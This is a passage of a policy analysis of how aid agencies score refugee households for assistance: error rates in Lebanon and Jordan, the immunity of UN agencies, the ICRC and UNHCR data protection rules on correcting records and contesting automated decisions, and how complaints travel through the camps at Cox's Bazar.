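An agency can calculate both kinds of error if it knows what a sample of households really spends:

exclusion error = needy households left out ÷ all needy households

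inclusion error = aided households that are not needy ÷ all aided households

In the Lebanon study, the exclusion error was 26.7% and the inclusion error 30.9%. For every 1,000 needy households, the formula selects 733 and misses 267, and it also selects about 328 households that spend more than $87 a head. The researchers' cost estimates assume that 110,000 of 200,000 families are needy, in which case the formula would miss about 29,000 needy families. These error rates reflect faults in both the formula and the records, because the researchers used UNHCR's data as it stood.

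A formula can work well on the sample used to build it and fail elsewhere, so in July 2018 UNHCR and WFP sent interviewers who did not know the scores to 521 other households in 11 of Lebanon's 26 districts. Both error rates were between 29% and 30%, slightly below the 31% to 32% that the researchers had estimated for the same districts. This was a fair test of whether the model keeps working for a few months, but it could not show how a model would perform during the economic collapse that followed, when the Lebanese pound fell from about 1,500 to the dollar to 15,000 by June 2021.

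Changing the algorithm made little difference. A random forest, a more flexible machine-learning method, cut the exclusion error to 23.1% but raised the inclusion error to 39.1%. Better information helped a little more. When Altındağ and colleagues simulated a conventional test, with a short survey of every household's living conditions and possessions, both errors fell by about two percentage points. At $25 a visit, the survey would cost about $5 million. That would pay a year's cash to more than 2,300 extra families, roughly the number the survey would save from wrongful exclusion. Most of the survey's advantage came from asking what type of housing a family has, such as a tent or an apartment. That question was about as informative as all the others about fridges, beds and leaking roofs, and UNHCR could add it to the registration record.

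The score did better than random selection. If half the households were chosen at random, the poorest tenth would receive about 10% of the money. Under the model they received 15.3% out of a possible 20%, so the formula missed nearly a quarter of them.

In all these figures, need means low spending, which is itself a rough measure because a family that borrows to feed its children spends more and looks better off. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) instead counts households as truly poor if their communities selected them. Refusing the same family could therefore be an exclusion error by one standard and correct by the other.

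### What a smaller budget does

When funding falls, the exclusion error rises even if the model doesn't change. The next table shows this with invented figures for a district of 1,000 households, 500 of them needy, whose ranking stays the same throughout.

| Households the budget covers | Needy households aided | Needy households left out | Exclusion error | Inclusion error | Needy left out by a perfect ranking |
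|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 365 | 135 | 27% | 27% | 0 |
| 250 | 205 | 295 | 59% | 18% | 250 |
| 100 | 88 | 412 | 82% | 12% | 400 |

The inclusion error falls as the budget shrinks, because the model is most likely to be right about the households at the very bottom of the ranking. An agency that reports only this error will therefore appear to do better after a budget cut. In the middle row, 250 of the 295 needy families who missed out would also have missed out under a perfect ranking, so most of them have nothing to gain from correcting their records.

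The two errors in the top row are equal because the district aids exactly as many households as are needy, so each needy household left out is matched by an aided household that isn't needy. An agency can keep the errors equal at any budget by redefining need. If the money covers 250 households, only the poorest 250 count as needy. Leaving out any of the other 250 then no longer counts as an error, though they are as poor as before. An exclusion error means little unless the agency also publishes the cutoff it used for need and how many people fall below it.

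Comparing each household's predicted income with a fixed line can produce very large errors. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) cites a study of nine African countries in which a basic proxy means test had an average exclusion error of about 72% and an inclusion error of about 37%. One likely reason is that predictions vary less than real spending does. A very poor family and a slightly poor one with the same traits get the same middling prediction, and few predictions fall below a low line. Lebanon's practice of ranking households and filling a quota avoids this problem, but its cut-off changes with the available funding.

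### Lebanon since the study

In 2021 and 2022 the agencies ran a nationwide trial of four measures for dividing the aid between districts: low spending, two measures of poor diet, and a wider index of deprivation. They randomly assigned each household to one of the four. Within a district, households with the lowest predicted spending still came first.

This choice made a large difference in the district of Zahle, which had 15.6% of the refugees below the spending line but only 4.9% of those short of food, since many lived cheaply in settlements amid farmland. Zahle received 15.6% of the money under the spending rule and 4.9% under the food rule. Two Zahle families with identical records and scores could therefore get different amounts, depending on which rule the lottery had assigned them. Across the country, at least one of the four rules would have changed the amount for about 35% of households.

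A family of five in the poorest tier received about $153 a month, more than the $90 that the median refugee household of that size spent. A family of the same size in the middle tier received about $53 in cash or $100 in food vouchers, and the least poor fifth of households received nothing.

Altındağ and colleagues measured how the aid affected families whose payments depended on which of the four rules was used. It reduced hardship by 0.02 to 0.21 standard deviations, depending on the measure, and this benefit did not differ much between the rules. School enrolment rose by 7 to 9 percentage points, but only among families chosen under two of the rules. The trial compared ways of dividing the money and did not change the household score, so the 2018 error rates remain the best published guide to how many needy refugees the Lebanese score misses.

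### Takaful, a state scheme in Jordan

Jordan's government scores its own citizens for a cash programme called Takaful, a useful comparison because outsiders have examined it from the applicants' side. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) draws on 70 interviews between 2021 and 2023, 36 of them with people who had applied.

The National Aid Fund, which runs the scheme, first checks whether a household meets basic conditions, such as having a citizen as its head and an income below the official poverty line. It then ranks the eligible households by a formula with 57 indicators, using records from 37 government agencies as well as the application form. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, and rejected applicants learned that they were "not among the poorest".

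The Fund told Human Rights Watch that it automatically excludes families that own a car less than five years old or a business worth 3,000 dinars (about $4,200). An older car only counts against a family, and about a quarter of the families on the scheme own one. High electricity use also counts against a family, although poor households often live in badly insulated flats with old appliances. The formula counts only the Jordanian members of a household. Jordanian women generally cannot pass on their citizenship, so the formula treats a Jordanian woman with a Syrian husband and three children as living alone. The Fund would not publish the full list of indicators or their weights, which it said were "constantly changing".

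The interviews prove that some of these rules exist and show how they affected particular families. They cannot be used to calculate an exclusion error, and many applicants were guessing at why they had been rejected. Estimates of coverage also conflict. The World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024) puts coverage at 62% of the poor in 2021, while Human Rights Watch quotes the International Labour Organization's finding that Jordan's social assistance reached less than a third of them. Part of the gap may come from temporary pandemic payments, which went to another 160,000 households that year.

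Human Rights Watch wanted Jordan to stop scoring people and move to universal benefits, such as a payment for every child. Jordan has instead expanded Takaful, the scheme that uses the scores. *Does Social Protection in Jordan Ensure Coverage for Vulnerable Groups?* (Alhawarin and Selwaness, 2026) reports that Takaful grew from 25,000 households in 2019 to 191,426 in 2024, and The Jordan Times reports 198,868 for 2025. In 2024 the government also approved using the underlying registry for five more services, including health insurance and energy support, so a family could lose several benefits at once because of one mistaken entry. The government expected to launch a new social registry by June 2026, according to Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program*.

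There is still no good public measure of whom the expanded scheme misses. In a 2025 survey, Alhawarin and Selwaness found that only 16% of the poorest tenth of Jordanian households reported any aid of this kind. But they found only about 85,000 recipient households, well under half the number in the Fund's records, and they suspect that people did not recognise Takaful under the name the interviewers used. Janz and Nimeh (2025), in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*, found that the money increased children's school enrolment and the employment of heads of household, with little improvement in income or assets.

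Refugees cannot apply to Jordan's National Aid Fund because, according to its *Stakeholder Engagement Plan* (2025), UN agencies and charities look after them. The 2025 survey found that 52% of refugee households in Jordan had some form of social protection, but only 1% did when UN aid was excluded. A refugee family that the UN agencies leave out therefore has almost no other source of support.

### Wrong data, a bad fit, an unjust line

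A person who says their score is wrong may be disputing the data, the formula or the cut-off. People on the Jordanian scheme disputed all three.

A man in the village of Burbaita lost out, he believed, because government records still showed a car that he had transferred to someone else fifteen days earlier. His complaint is about the data, so if he is right, the Fund can check the transfer, correct the entry and run the formula again. According to a World Bank fact sheet, applicants who think their data is incorrect may complain, and the Fund verifies the data and makes corrections.

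Mariam, who lives in the same village, has no error in her record to correct, because her family does own a car. They use it to fetch water, and sometimes they cannot afford the diesel. Jordanian families with cars are presumably richer on average than those without, and the formula applies that average to her. To fix her case, the Fund would need to let someone override the score after seeing how the family lives. For the women with foreign husbands, it would have to change the rule on who counts as a household member.

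Which of these two complaints applies depends on which facts the record has fields for. Suppose the father in the invented family of four, with its predicted spending of $95, has injured his back and cannot work. If the injury qualifies as a disability, a clerk can tick the box, the prediction drops to $77 and the family gets aid. If it doesn't qualify, the record is already correct and the formula still counts him as an earner.

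If a family's complaint is about the cut-off, nothing in its file will help. The household with a correct prediction of $83 is poor by the programme's own standard, but it gets nothing when the line drops to $75. Only the people who set the line and the budget can answer that complaint. Such complaints are probably a large share of the total. The Fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022 and attributed the number to its tightening of the criteria.

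Correcting errors has a further limit when an agency ranks households for a fixed number of places. If a successful appeal lowers a family's predicted spending enough for it to qualify, the last household that had qualified loses its place through no fault of its own, unless the agency has kept money in reserve.

Applicants often cannot tell which kind of complaint applies to their case. Fatima, a mother of four and the widow of an Egyptian, suspected that her marriage had counted against her. She appealed online, and the Fund upheld its decision without explaining it. The World Bank fact sheet, which seems to be later than most of the interviews, claims that applicants can see their score and the reasons for exclusion. If so, that is an improvement, though Fatima could not have learned from a reason such as "score too high" that the formula had left out her children.

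### Is scoring better than the alternatives?

Agencies defend eligibility scores by comparing them with the alternatives, because they have to ration aid somehow. They could cut everyone's aid equally, or let staff or communities choose who gets it. They could also divide people into broad groups, like the aid categories in Kenya's refugee camps, but they would still need a way to decide who belongs in each group.

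The case for scoring over staff discretion is strong. Clerks who pick beneficiaries can favour relatives or take bribes, while a formula gives identical records the same score. In Lebanon, neither refugees nor field staff could alter the scores, and Altındağ and colleagues report no sign of manipulation around the cut-offs in earlier years. The World Bank makes the same argument for Jordan, where the platform "eliminates human decision" in calculating the score. But the secrecy that protects the score also means that the field workers refugees can reach cannot explain it. Secrecy doesn't necessarily create trust either. Nine people told Human Rights Watch that they thought nepotism or corruption tainted the selection, though the organisation could not verify this.

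Discretion also enters when people choose the indicators and set cutoffs, such as five years for a car's age, and when they check applications. Jordan's Fund does this through home visits, and one couple said that an interviewer on a video call had asked them to point the camera at "something messy".

The main alternative to a formula is to let communities choose who receives aid. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on modelling aid decisions, summarises the evidence as a trade of accuracy for legitimacy. People tend to be happier with a list that their neighbours drew up, even when it identifies no more of the poor. Neighbours may know about an injury that a formula might miss, but they may also be biased against a family they dislike.

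Giving every household an equal, smaller grant is harder to dismiss. Suppose the money pays for full grants to 55% of households, the share in the Lebanon study. Equal division gives every family 55% of a grant. Under the score, a needy family has a 73% chance of a full grant and a 27% chance of nothing. The needy as a group get more money from the score, which is the agencies' best argument for it. But the whole loss falls on a minority who are just as poor and whose traits happened to make them look less needy. If 55% of a grant would keep a family fed, equal cuts look fairer to me, but if it would leave everybody hungry, the score is easier to defend.

 

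Scoring is weakest near the cut-off. Refugees have mostly lost the possessions that distinguish richer households from poorer ones, and the more similar households look in the data, the more needy people a formula will leave out. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* shows that, under fairly general assumptions, some other rule does at least as well as one that treats predicted incomes as exact, and sometimes does better. The Lebanese tiers soften the drop in aid for some families, but a one-dollar difference in predicted spending can still mean receiving $53 a month instead of $153. The trial found that aid helped families near the cut-off about equally whichever rule had selected them, so an agency probably loses little by giving a marginal appellant the benefit of the doubt.

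## What rights people have against an aid agency

An agency can choose to give a family near the cut-off the benefit of the doubt, but the family usually cannot make it do so. UN agencies usually have immunity in national courts, so most of the rights people can claim come from the agency's own rules. Those rules mainly concern personal data, so they are more useful for disputing a record than a score.

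### Immunity and its purpose

Article 105 of the UN Charter gives the organisation the privileges and immunities it needs to fulfil its purposes. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations goes much further, making the UN immune from every kind of legal process unless it expressly waives its immunity in a particular case. UN officials are also immune for their official acts, so a refugee who is refused a ration cannot sue the clerk instead. The Secretary-General may waive an official's immunity, and should do so where the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN.

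UNHCR relies on this convention in its main rules on handling people's data, the *General Policy on Personal Data Protection and Privacy* (2022). The policy preserves the agency's immunities in general and specifically for complaints. The convention also protects UN documents wherever they are, so a judge could not have ordered UNHCR to hand over its files even in a case like the Kenyan one over double registration, from which the agency was absent.

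The ICRC is a private association under Swiss law, not part of the UN. Its mandate comes from the Geneva Conventions, and it obtains its immunities country by country, through agreements and national legislation. Two ICRC lawyers, Raab-Gray and Marelli, discuss one such agreement, with Luxembourg, in *Inviolability in the digital era* (2025).

*Data Protection Principles in Humanitarian Action* (Marelli, 2024) explains that immunity is meant to let international organisations carry out the mandate that states gave them without any one state controlling them. Immunity also protects refugees. If a host government's courts could give orders to UNHCR, a compliant judge could make it hand over the names of everyone who had fled from an opposition region. Under the ICRC's rules, staff must clear every reply to such a request with the organisation's Data Protection Office, and may share data only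 if this is unlikely to create disproportionate risks for the person, their family or their community.

But the immunity that protects the database from governments also prevents a mother from asking a judge to find out why her family lost its food. The drafters of the 1946 convention partly foresaw this and required the UN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for disputes of a private-law character. In practice, the UN decides which disputes qualify. After peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed some 10,000 people, the UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation. The victims sued in New York, arguing that the UN could not rely on immunity when it had offered them no other way to settle their claims. The American courts rejected this argument, and the appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2016. A family that has lost a ration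 has a weaker case, since it has no contract with the agency and the UN could say that distributing aid is not a private-law matter.

European judges have been a little more open to the argument. In a 1999 case about workers at the European Space Agency, the European Court of Human Rights said an important factor was whether claimants had a reasonable alternative to the courts. But in a 2013 case about the Srebrenica massacre, it held that the lack of an alternative did not by itself override the UN's immunity.

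Marelli describes international organisations as forming their own "jurisdiction", with internal bodies to monitor and enforce the rules. That is a fair answer to the critics only if those bodies can perform some of the functions of a court, and agencies differ widely in how close theirs come to doing so.

### Suing a charity instead

Charities do not have the legal immunity that UN agencies have. They come under the law of the country where they work, and Marelli notes that a person may be able to sue them or complain to a data protection authority. Since charities often deal with people directly on behalf of UN agencies, this might seem to offer a way to challenge those agencies' decisions.

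People's rights against an aid agency depend on who made the decision. Data protection law puts most of the responsibility on the "data controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A "data processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. Marelli gives the example of an international organisation that collects people's identities and hires a local charity to help deliver the aid. The charity has to follow the organisation's instructions, so it is only a processor. A family in this situation could sue the charity but not the international organisation, which made the decision. If a charity registers people for its own programme, it is the controller and the family's position is better, provided that the country has a data protection law and a regulator that responds to complaints.

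### What the ICRC handbook asks for

Marelli, who heads the ICRC's Data Protection Office, also edited the *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action*, now in its third edition (2024), which gives guidance for the whole sector. Marelli recommends that international organisations take it into account when they write or interpret their own rules, but it is not binding and refugees cannot enforce it. People in a dispute can mainly use it as a standard to quote.

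The handbook includes four rights that bear on a wrong decision.

- Access. People may ask, orally or in writing and free of charge, whether an organisation holds data about them and what it says. Staff should explain the answer in terms the person can understand and translate it if necessary, which rules out replying with codes and abbreviations.
- Correction. People may have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed.
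- Erasure. People may have data deleted when the organisation no longer needs it, when they withdraw consent and there is no other basis for keeping it, or when they object successfully.
- Objection. People may object to the use of their data on compelling grounds to do with their own situation.

Allowing oral requests helps people who cannot write. Even before anyone complains, organisations should take all reasonable steps to avoid excluding a person from a programme because of data that may be incorrect. An agency that already doubts a record, such as one in WFP's queue of unresolved duplicates in Aden, would therefore have to settle the doubt before cutting the person off.

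The family from the earlier example, whose record is missing a child, could use these rights to try to correct it. The mother asks a clerk what the file contains. The clerk checks who she is and reads it out. It lists two children instead of three, so she asks for the third to be added. For a misspelt name or an old telephone number, Marelli thinks proof may not be crucial. For facts that bear on the organisation's findings, such as legal identity or humanitarian status, staff may demand proof and judge how credible the person is. A missing child affects how much aid the family gets, so the agency will probably want evidence, and a child born on the road may have no birth certificate. Marelli warns that such demands should not put an unreasonable burden of proof on people and so stop them from getting their data corrected. On a sensible reading of this warning, a midwife's word or the sight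 of the child should be enough.

The clerk then updates the file, which satisfies the right to correction. But that right does not require the agency to recalculate the score before the next annual selection, or to pay the months of aid the family lost because of the mistake. Under these rules alone, a family that now qualifies might still wait most of a year for its money.

### Where the handbook's advice conflicts

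Staff must have satisfactory proof of identity before they show someone a file, correct or erase it, or accept an objection. This rule is justified, because without it a violent husband or an informer could get somebody's address. But a dispute over a match is itself a dispute about identity. A man whose fingerprints no longer match his record has to prove that he is the person in the record, to staff who usually check with a scanner. Someone caught by a false duplicate flag has to prove that they are not the other person. The handbook doesn't specify the form of proof, so an agency can accept a card, an old photograph or a neighbour's testimony. It could also insist on a fingerprint and still claim to be following the guidance.

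The limits on access are equally flexible. An organisation may always refuse if access would jeopardise its humanitarian aims or put its staff at risk, and it may sometimes withhold internal documents. An eligibility formula is an internal document, and an agency that fears applicants will tailor their answers to it can easily argue for keeping it secret. Marelli asks organisations to document their reasons for refusing as far as they can, but does not ask them to give those reasons to the person who requested access.

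The right to object is weakest for those who depend most on aid. An organisation may override an objection if it has compelling grounds, and should then, if possible, tell the person they can seek a review. In *Biometrics* (2024), Marelli admits that somebody who relies on aid to survive has very little opportunity to refuse to give biometrics. He therefore doubts that their consent is always valid, and allows organisations to rely on other legal grounds, such as the public interest. The handbook's advice on artificial intelligence adds that organisations relying on the public interest may not have to honour a request to opt out. An agency may therefore have good reason to stop asking for consent, but doing so can leave people less able to refuse.

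When consent is the legal basis, the list of things to tell people includes the logic behind any automated decision. The shorter minimum list for every other basis leaves it out, though people may ask for more. The advice on artificial intelligence, however, treats an explanation of the logic as essential for anyone subject to an automated decision. An agency that follows only the minimum list can tell a rejected family whom to contact but not how it chose recipients.

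Protecting people's privacy can also remove the evidence needed to contest a match. Marelli advises organisations to delete raw biometric data once they have processed it, and suggests that taking several fingerprints plus an iris scan may be excessive when one fingerprint would do. Both are sound precautions against theft, but a single fingerprint would produce many false flags in a database of millions. An adjudicator also needs a record to compare in order to clear a wrongly flagged newcomer, and UNHCR's anonymous iris scans in Pakistan did not provide one. An agency would do better to keep a photograph and the date and place of enrolment, under tight control, for as long as someone might dispute the match.

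Marelli says organisations that use biometrics should build the means for people to see, correct and delete their data and to object. He calls it "advisable" for them to define complaint procedures in their policies and put them into practice, but he sets no deadline for an answer and does not discuss whether the person should keep receiving food in the meantime. Prepare Center's workshop note, *Data Protection as a Pillar of Humanitarian Accountability* (2026), goes further, calling for safe channels through which people can challenge automated decisions without retaliation or loss of aid.

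### A human must make the final decision

The strongest protection in the handbook is people's right not to be subject to a decision made by technology alone if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Aid organisations should therefore not let a machine exclude somebody from a programme, or harm them in some other way, without human intervention. One of the handbook's examples is Sweden, where a government system wrongly denied benefits to thousands of unemployed people.

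Under the rule, the reviewer must have the authority and the ability to change the result, so it is not enough for a person to merely sign off the computer's list. Reviewers should be able to examine all the facts from scratch and reach a conclusion without considering what the machine proposed. The handbook's reason is that people tend to trust software they take to be infallible, or may not understand it well enough to see where it went wrong.

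Several, but not all, of the systems described so far would fail this test. A duplicate check comes close to passing if an adjudicator opens both records and can reject the match. The adjudicator cannot ignore the flag, since it is the reason for the review, but can compare the records before looking at the similarity score. A scanner at a distribution point fails if a mismatch means no food and nobody present can overrule it. The rule concerns the decision about each household, and in Lebanon neither refugees nor field staff could alter a score, although UNHCR and WFP could argue that people chose the formula and set the cut-off.

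Agencies restrict overrides to prevent corruption, but they can offer a real review without undermining that aim if the reviewer has the power to overrule decisions, does not hand out the food, works from a written record of reasons, and knows that somebody checks a sample of their decisions. Such a review takes more staff, and agencies were losing staff in 2025.

The cost of reviews depends on who gets one. By the Lebanon study's figures, about 90,000 refugee families went without aid. If each review cost $25, the study's price for a short home visit, reviewing all of them would cost about $2.25 million.

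| Who gets a fresh review | Families | Cost | Families that sum would support for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every family refused | 90,000 | $2.25 million | about 1,000 |
| One refused family in ten, on request | 9,000 | $225,000 | about 100 |

A proper review would probably cost more than a short visit, but the proportions would stay the same. The handbook leaves organisations to consider whether automated decisions would be acceptable if people could ask for human review afterwards, and notes that the case for using the technology may then be in doubt. Review on request is affordable, but a family that never asks gets only the automated decision, and the families least likely to ask are probably those with the least education and the most to fear.

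A reviewer also needs facts that the automated system did not have. The rule would help the Jordanian mother whose car counted against her only if "all the facts" includes what a visitor would see at her house.

### The ICRC's rules and its Data Protection Commission

The ICRC has made much of this binding on itself through its rules on personal data protection. Its governing Assembly adopted the latest text in April 2025, and *Правила МККК по защите персональных данных* (2026) is the ICRC's Russian edition of it.

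Under Article 12, the ICRC may not make a decision by automated means alone if it has legal effects or seriously harms the person, unless the person consents or their contract with the ICRC requires it. For decisions based only on profiling, consent is the only exception. Even when an exception applies, people must at least be able to reach ICRC staff, give their point of view and contest the decision. Staff must also tell people, in simple language, when the ICRC uses such systems, what logic they follow and what the consequences may be.

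The right to correction in the ICRC's rules is narrower than the one in the handbook. Staff may refuse a correction if they cannot verify who the person is. They may also refuse if the disputed entry is an assessment by ICRC staff, such as a note that a household "seems to cope well", and the person cannot provide enough evidence that it is wrong. A family would probably struggle to disprove such a note except by asking someone to come and look again. The ICRC's Directorate can also adopt temporary measures that depart from the rules if the organization's humanitarian mandate or neutrality is at risk.

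A person can complain to any ICRC staff member or directly to the Data Protection Office, which must send the case to the Data Protection Commission if it cannot resolve it. Each ICRC delegation must also have a representative whose duties include making sure that people can complain. The office is independent of management, and the organisation may not punish the office's staff for doing their job. In an emergency, the office can impose temporary measures itself. Its ICRC page lists a postal address in Geneva, a Swiss telephone number and an email address, so for most people in a war zone the local delegation is the only realistic place to complain.

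The Commission is the most court-like body in any of these systems. Under the ICRC's *Rules of Procedure of the Data Protection Independent Control Commission*, in force since December 2017, it can examine any question of fact, see every document and question the staff involved. It must acknowledge an application within three days and decide within seven whether to suspend the disputed decision while it considers the case. It can also order provisional measures to protect the applicant from irreparable damage. Its final decisions bind the ICRC, but for someone about to lose food, the power to suspend may matter more.

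It is unclear whether a person can apply directly to the Commission. The 2025 rules allow it if the Data Protection Office has not passed the case on, and the ICRC page about the Commission agrees. But under the 2017 procedure, an application is admissible only if the head of the office refers it after trying and failing to settle the matter. The application must also be signed, summarise the arguments and name the data protection rules that the ICRC allegedly broke. Read literally, the 2017 procedure would exclude everyone whom the 2025 rules allow to apply directly. The Commission can revise its procedure at any time and presumably would not reject a desperate applicant on this ground. Still, a person who cannot read will need a helper to write the application, and the Commission may ask the helper to prove that they have authority to act.

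Other features favour the organisation. The Commission can decide cases without a hearing. Only the head of the Data Protection Office may ask it to reconsider a decision, and only on the basis of new findings, so an applicant who loses has no further recourse. Its members include specialists in data protection law, computing and human rights, but one member, a professor of medical ethics, has also sat in the ICRC's Assembly since 2022. The procedure handles conflicts of interest by requiring members to declare them. The published list of members may be out of date, since the chair's four-year term began in September 2016 and could be renewed only once.

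Outsiders cannot judge how this works, because the Commission meets in private, keeps its files confidential and destroys them after 30 years. It reports annually to the Assembly. The ICRC's page about the Commission lists no decisions, so they cannot tell whether an aid recipient has ever brought or won a case there.

The Commission can rule only on whether the ICRC followed its data protection rules. A family that the ICRC left out by mistake could argue that its record was inaccurate or that a machine made the decision alone. But a hungry family has no data protection claim if a human assessor recorded its details correctly and placed it just short of the eligibility cutoff.

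### UNHCR's policy and its missing committee

UNHCR's 2022 policy gives people the same basic rights to information, access, correction, deletion and objection. UNHCR tells people about these rights in local notices, such as its *Data protection and privacy notice*, which lists what people may ask for and states that the agency will review each request under its own policies. It may refuse a request that is "manifestly unfounded", for example, or one that conflicts with overriding operational needs. It must record every refusal and explain it to the person in writing, even though many refugees cannot read.

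The policy defines an automated decision as one made "without review or intervention by an individual". An official who glances at a list and approves it may therefore be enough to take the decision outside the rule, whereas the handbook would treat this as a token gesture. UNHCR also allows itself more exceptions than the ICRC does. It may use fully automated decisions with consent, for a contract, or whenever a UN body or one of UNHCR's own policies or administrative instructions explicitly authorises them, so it can exempt itself. It must assess and reduce the risks of such decisions, but unlike the ICRC's rules, the policy does not give people a right to human review of the result.

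A complaint goes first to the "Personal Data Controller", UNHCR's term for the staff member, generally the most senior, with authority over the data in question. People who get an unsatisfactory answer, or none, can then file what the policy calls a redress request. The policy does not say how long they must wait for an answer before filing one.

Redress requests are meant to go to a Personal Data Protection Review Committee, which reviews each case independently and makes a recommendation to the High Commissioner, the head of UNHCR. The High Commissioner appoints the committee's members, at least one from outside the agency, and makes the final decision. If the request succeeds, the remedy can be information, a copy of the data, correction or deletion of the data, a halt to its use, or a written apology. UNHCR always excludes financial compensation, and the list of remedies does not include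 restoring aid, though a correction might lead to it.

The redress procedure also has a gap. A request must concern one of the five basic rights, and the policy lists the rule on automated decisions separately, as an operational standard. Someone cut off by a computer alone could therefore complain to the manager but could not ask the committee to enforce that rule. They would have to base the request on one of the five rights, for example by saying that nobody told them the decision was automated.

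UNHCR's own employees have more recourse than refugees do. A staff member who disagrees with the High Commissioner's decision may still have the right to challenge it through the UN's internal justice system, which has professional judges. A refugee has only whatever "amicable resolution" UNHCR may decide to offer in a separate instruction.

The committee does not seem to have started work. Under the policy, the redress procedure should have applied to refugees by the end of 2023. In an article for UNHCR about the new policy, Buyukyagcioglu and Maury wrote that it would introduce the committee and foresaw a three-year transition. UNHCR's *Data protection*, an undated page on its website, still describes what the committee will do "once established", and there is no public sign of members or cases. Other parts of the framework are late too. In its *DPM Privacy Notice* (2026), UNHCR told its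 staff that it was still finalising the schedules for how long it keeps their data.

If the manager turns down a refugee before the committee meets, the policy gives the refugee no further recourse until it does. Under UNHCR's *Privacy Notice* (2026), which the agency updated in July for people in Malaysia, anyone who suspects misconduct with their data can write to the Inspector General's Office. That may help against a corrupt official, but most incorrect records involve no misconduct.

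| | ICRC | UNHCR |
|---|---|---|
| First to hear a complaint | Any staff member, or the Data Protection Office | The manager responsible for the data |
| Independent review | Data Protection Commission | Review Committee, apparently not yet sitting |
| Final decision | The Commission, binding on the ICRC | The High Commissioner, on the committee's recommendation |
| Right to contest a fully automated decision | Yes | Not stated |
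| Power to suspend a decision during the case | Yes | Not stated |
| Compensation | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Publication | Files confidential | The policy promises public information about decisions |

UNHCR's promise to publish is better than the ICRC's secrecy. Publication would let refugees and their advisers learn from earlier cases, but so far there are none.

### Decisions that belong to WFP

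UNHCR's policy does not bind WFP, which often decides who receives food aid. Under WFP's 2016 guide to protecting beneficiaries' personal data, staff are also expected to let people see and correct their records. But the guide predates much of WFP's current scoring, and people cannot take WFP to court either, because it is part of the UN and has immunity. Someone who disputes a WFP score depends mainly on the complaint channels in their own country.

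UNHCR and WFP also share data under a global addendum to their memorandum of understanding. If UNHCR adds the missing child to the family's record, the ration will not change until the correction reaches WFP's system. UNHCR's policy contains no explicit duty to tell everyone who received the old version, so the mother may have to contest the same error again with WFP.

### What a person in Europe could do

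By comparison, a refugee in Lyon whose benefits a French public office stopped based on a score could turn to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have significant effects. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, notes that European law gives people extra protection where nobody is genuinely involved in the decision. The refugee could ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision and, where the law permits a fully automated decision, could usually demand a human review and contest the result. If the office corrected the data, it would have to tell others who had received it, unless that was impossible or took disproportionate effort. The refugee could also complain to the national regulator for free, sue, and claim compensation.

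The EU's AI Act will add duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits. These systems will need effective human oversight, and authorities will have to tell people when they use one on them. Scanners used only for verification do not count as high-risk biometric systems, so the Act would do less for a person whose fingerprints fail verification. The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027.

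The GDPR and the AI Act do little for people in a camp in Kenya or Lebanon. The GDPR covers organisations established in the EU and those that offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour. The AI Act mostly covers systems sold or used in the EU, or whose results are used there. Neither law covers a score that UNHCR computes in Beirut for families in Lebanon, and the UN maintains its immunity even where it has offices in Europe. The UN and the EU have exchanged letters about this, which Christina Vasala Kokkinaki analyses in a chapter of a Routledge book on data protection and humanitarian action.

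The exception is a charity based in the EU. If a French organisation registers displaced people in Chad as part of its own work, the GDPR can apply to those records even though they were collected outside the EU. A woman wrongly struck off the organisation's list could then legally complain to the data protection regulator in Paris, but she would need to know that the regulator exists and have someone help her write to it.

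## How a complaint travels and why many are never made

Few families in refugee camps can turn to a court or a regulator, so a wrong decision usually stands unless they complain to the agency and the agency corrects it. Agencies receive many messages through their complaint channels, but most are requests for help, and the staff who take them can rarely change a record or a score.

### From the food queue to the registration record

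Suppose the family whose record is missing a child lives in the camps around Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh, and the mother cannot read. Bangladesh hosts 1.19 million Rohingya refugees from Myanmar. UNHCR and the government keep a joint database of the refugees, and WFP supplies the food. Since April 2026, WFP has set each household's monthly amount by how short of food it judges the household to be. WFP says extremely food-insecure households in Cox's Bazar get $12 per person, so the missing entry would cost such a family $12 a month.

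At the distribution point, the list shows four people, and the mother gets food for four. The clerk may see three children standing beside her but usually has no permission to edit the record, so she has to find someone who will write down her complaint. She might be able to do this on site. According to UNHCR's *Quarterly Protection & Solutions Report* (2026), UNHCR and WFP set up joint help desks at food distribution points before the new food categories took effect. She could also call a 24-hour helpline, or tell a volunteer or a religious leader. Religious leaders referred more than 3,500 cases to service providers in the first three months of 2026.

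The worker who hears the complaint opens a ticket and picks a category for it. The mother will probably say that her food is short. If the worker files this under food, the ticket may go to WFP, whose staff will find that they issued the correct amount for a household of four. The ticket needs to reach UNHCR's registration team, because the mistake is in the registration record. If the mother can't read, she can't check what the worker typed.

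Registration staff can edit the record once they accept that the child exists and belongs to the family. They will probably want a birth certificate, and getting one can depend on the government. UNHCR reports that slow registration of marriages and divorces can hold up birth registration, and it has had to raise these delays with the Camps-in-Charge, the government officials who run the camps. After the correction, the new household size still has to reach WFP's list. Somebody should then tell the mother about the update, or she will only find out at the next distribution.

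| Step | Who deals with her | What that person can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution point | A clerk for WFP or a partner charity | Nothing beyond the amount on the list |
| Help desk, helpline or community worker | Staff or volunteers | The wording and category of the ticket |
| Referral | UNHCR's registration team, sometimes after a government office has issued papers | The household record |
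| Ration list | WFP | The amount of food, once it has the new household size |
| Reply | Whoever closes the ticket | Nothing |

UNHCR's channels took 18 days on average to resolve an entry in early 2026. At that pace the mother could have the right ration by the next month, but the average includes simple questions that a desk can answer on the spot.

### Closed tickets and corrected records

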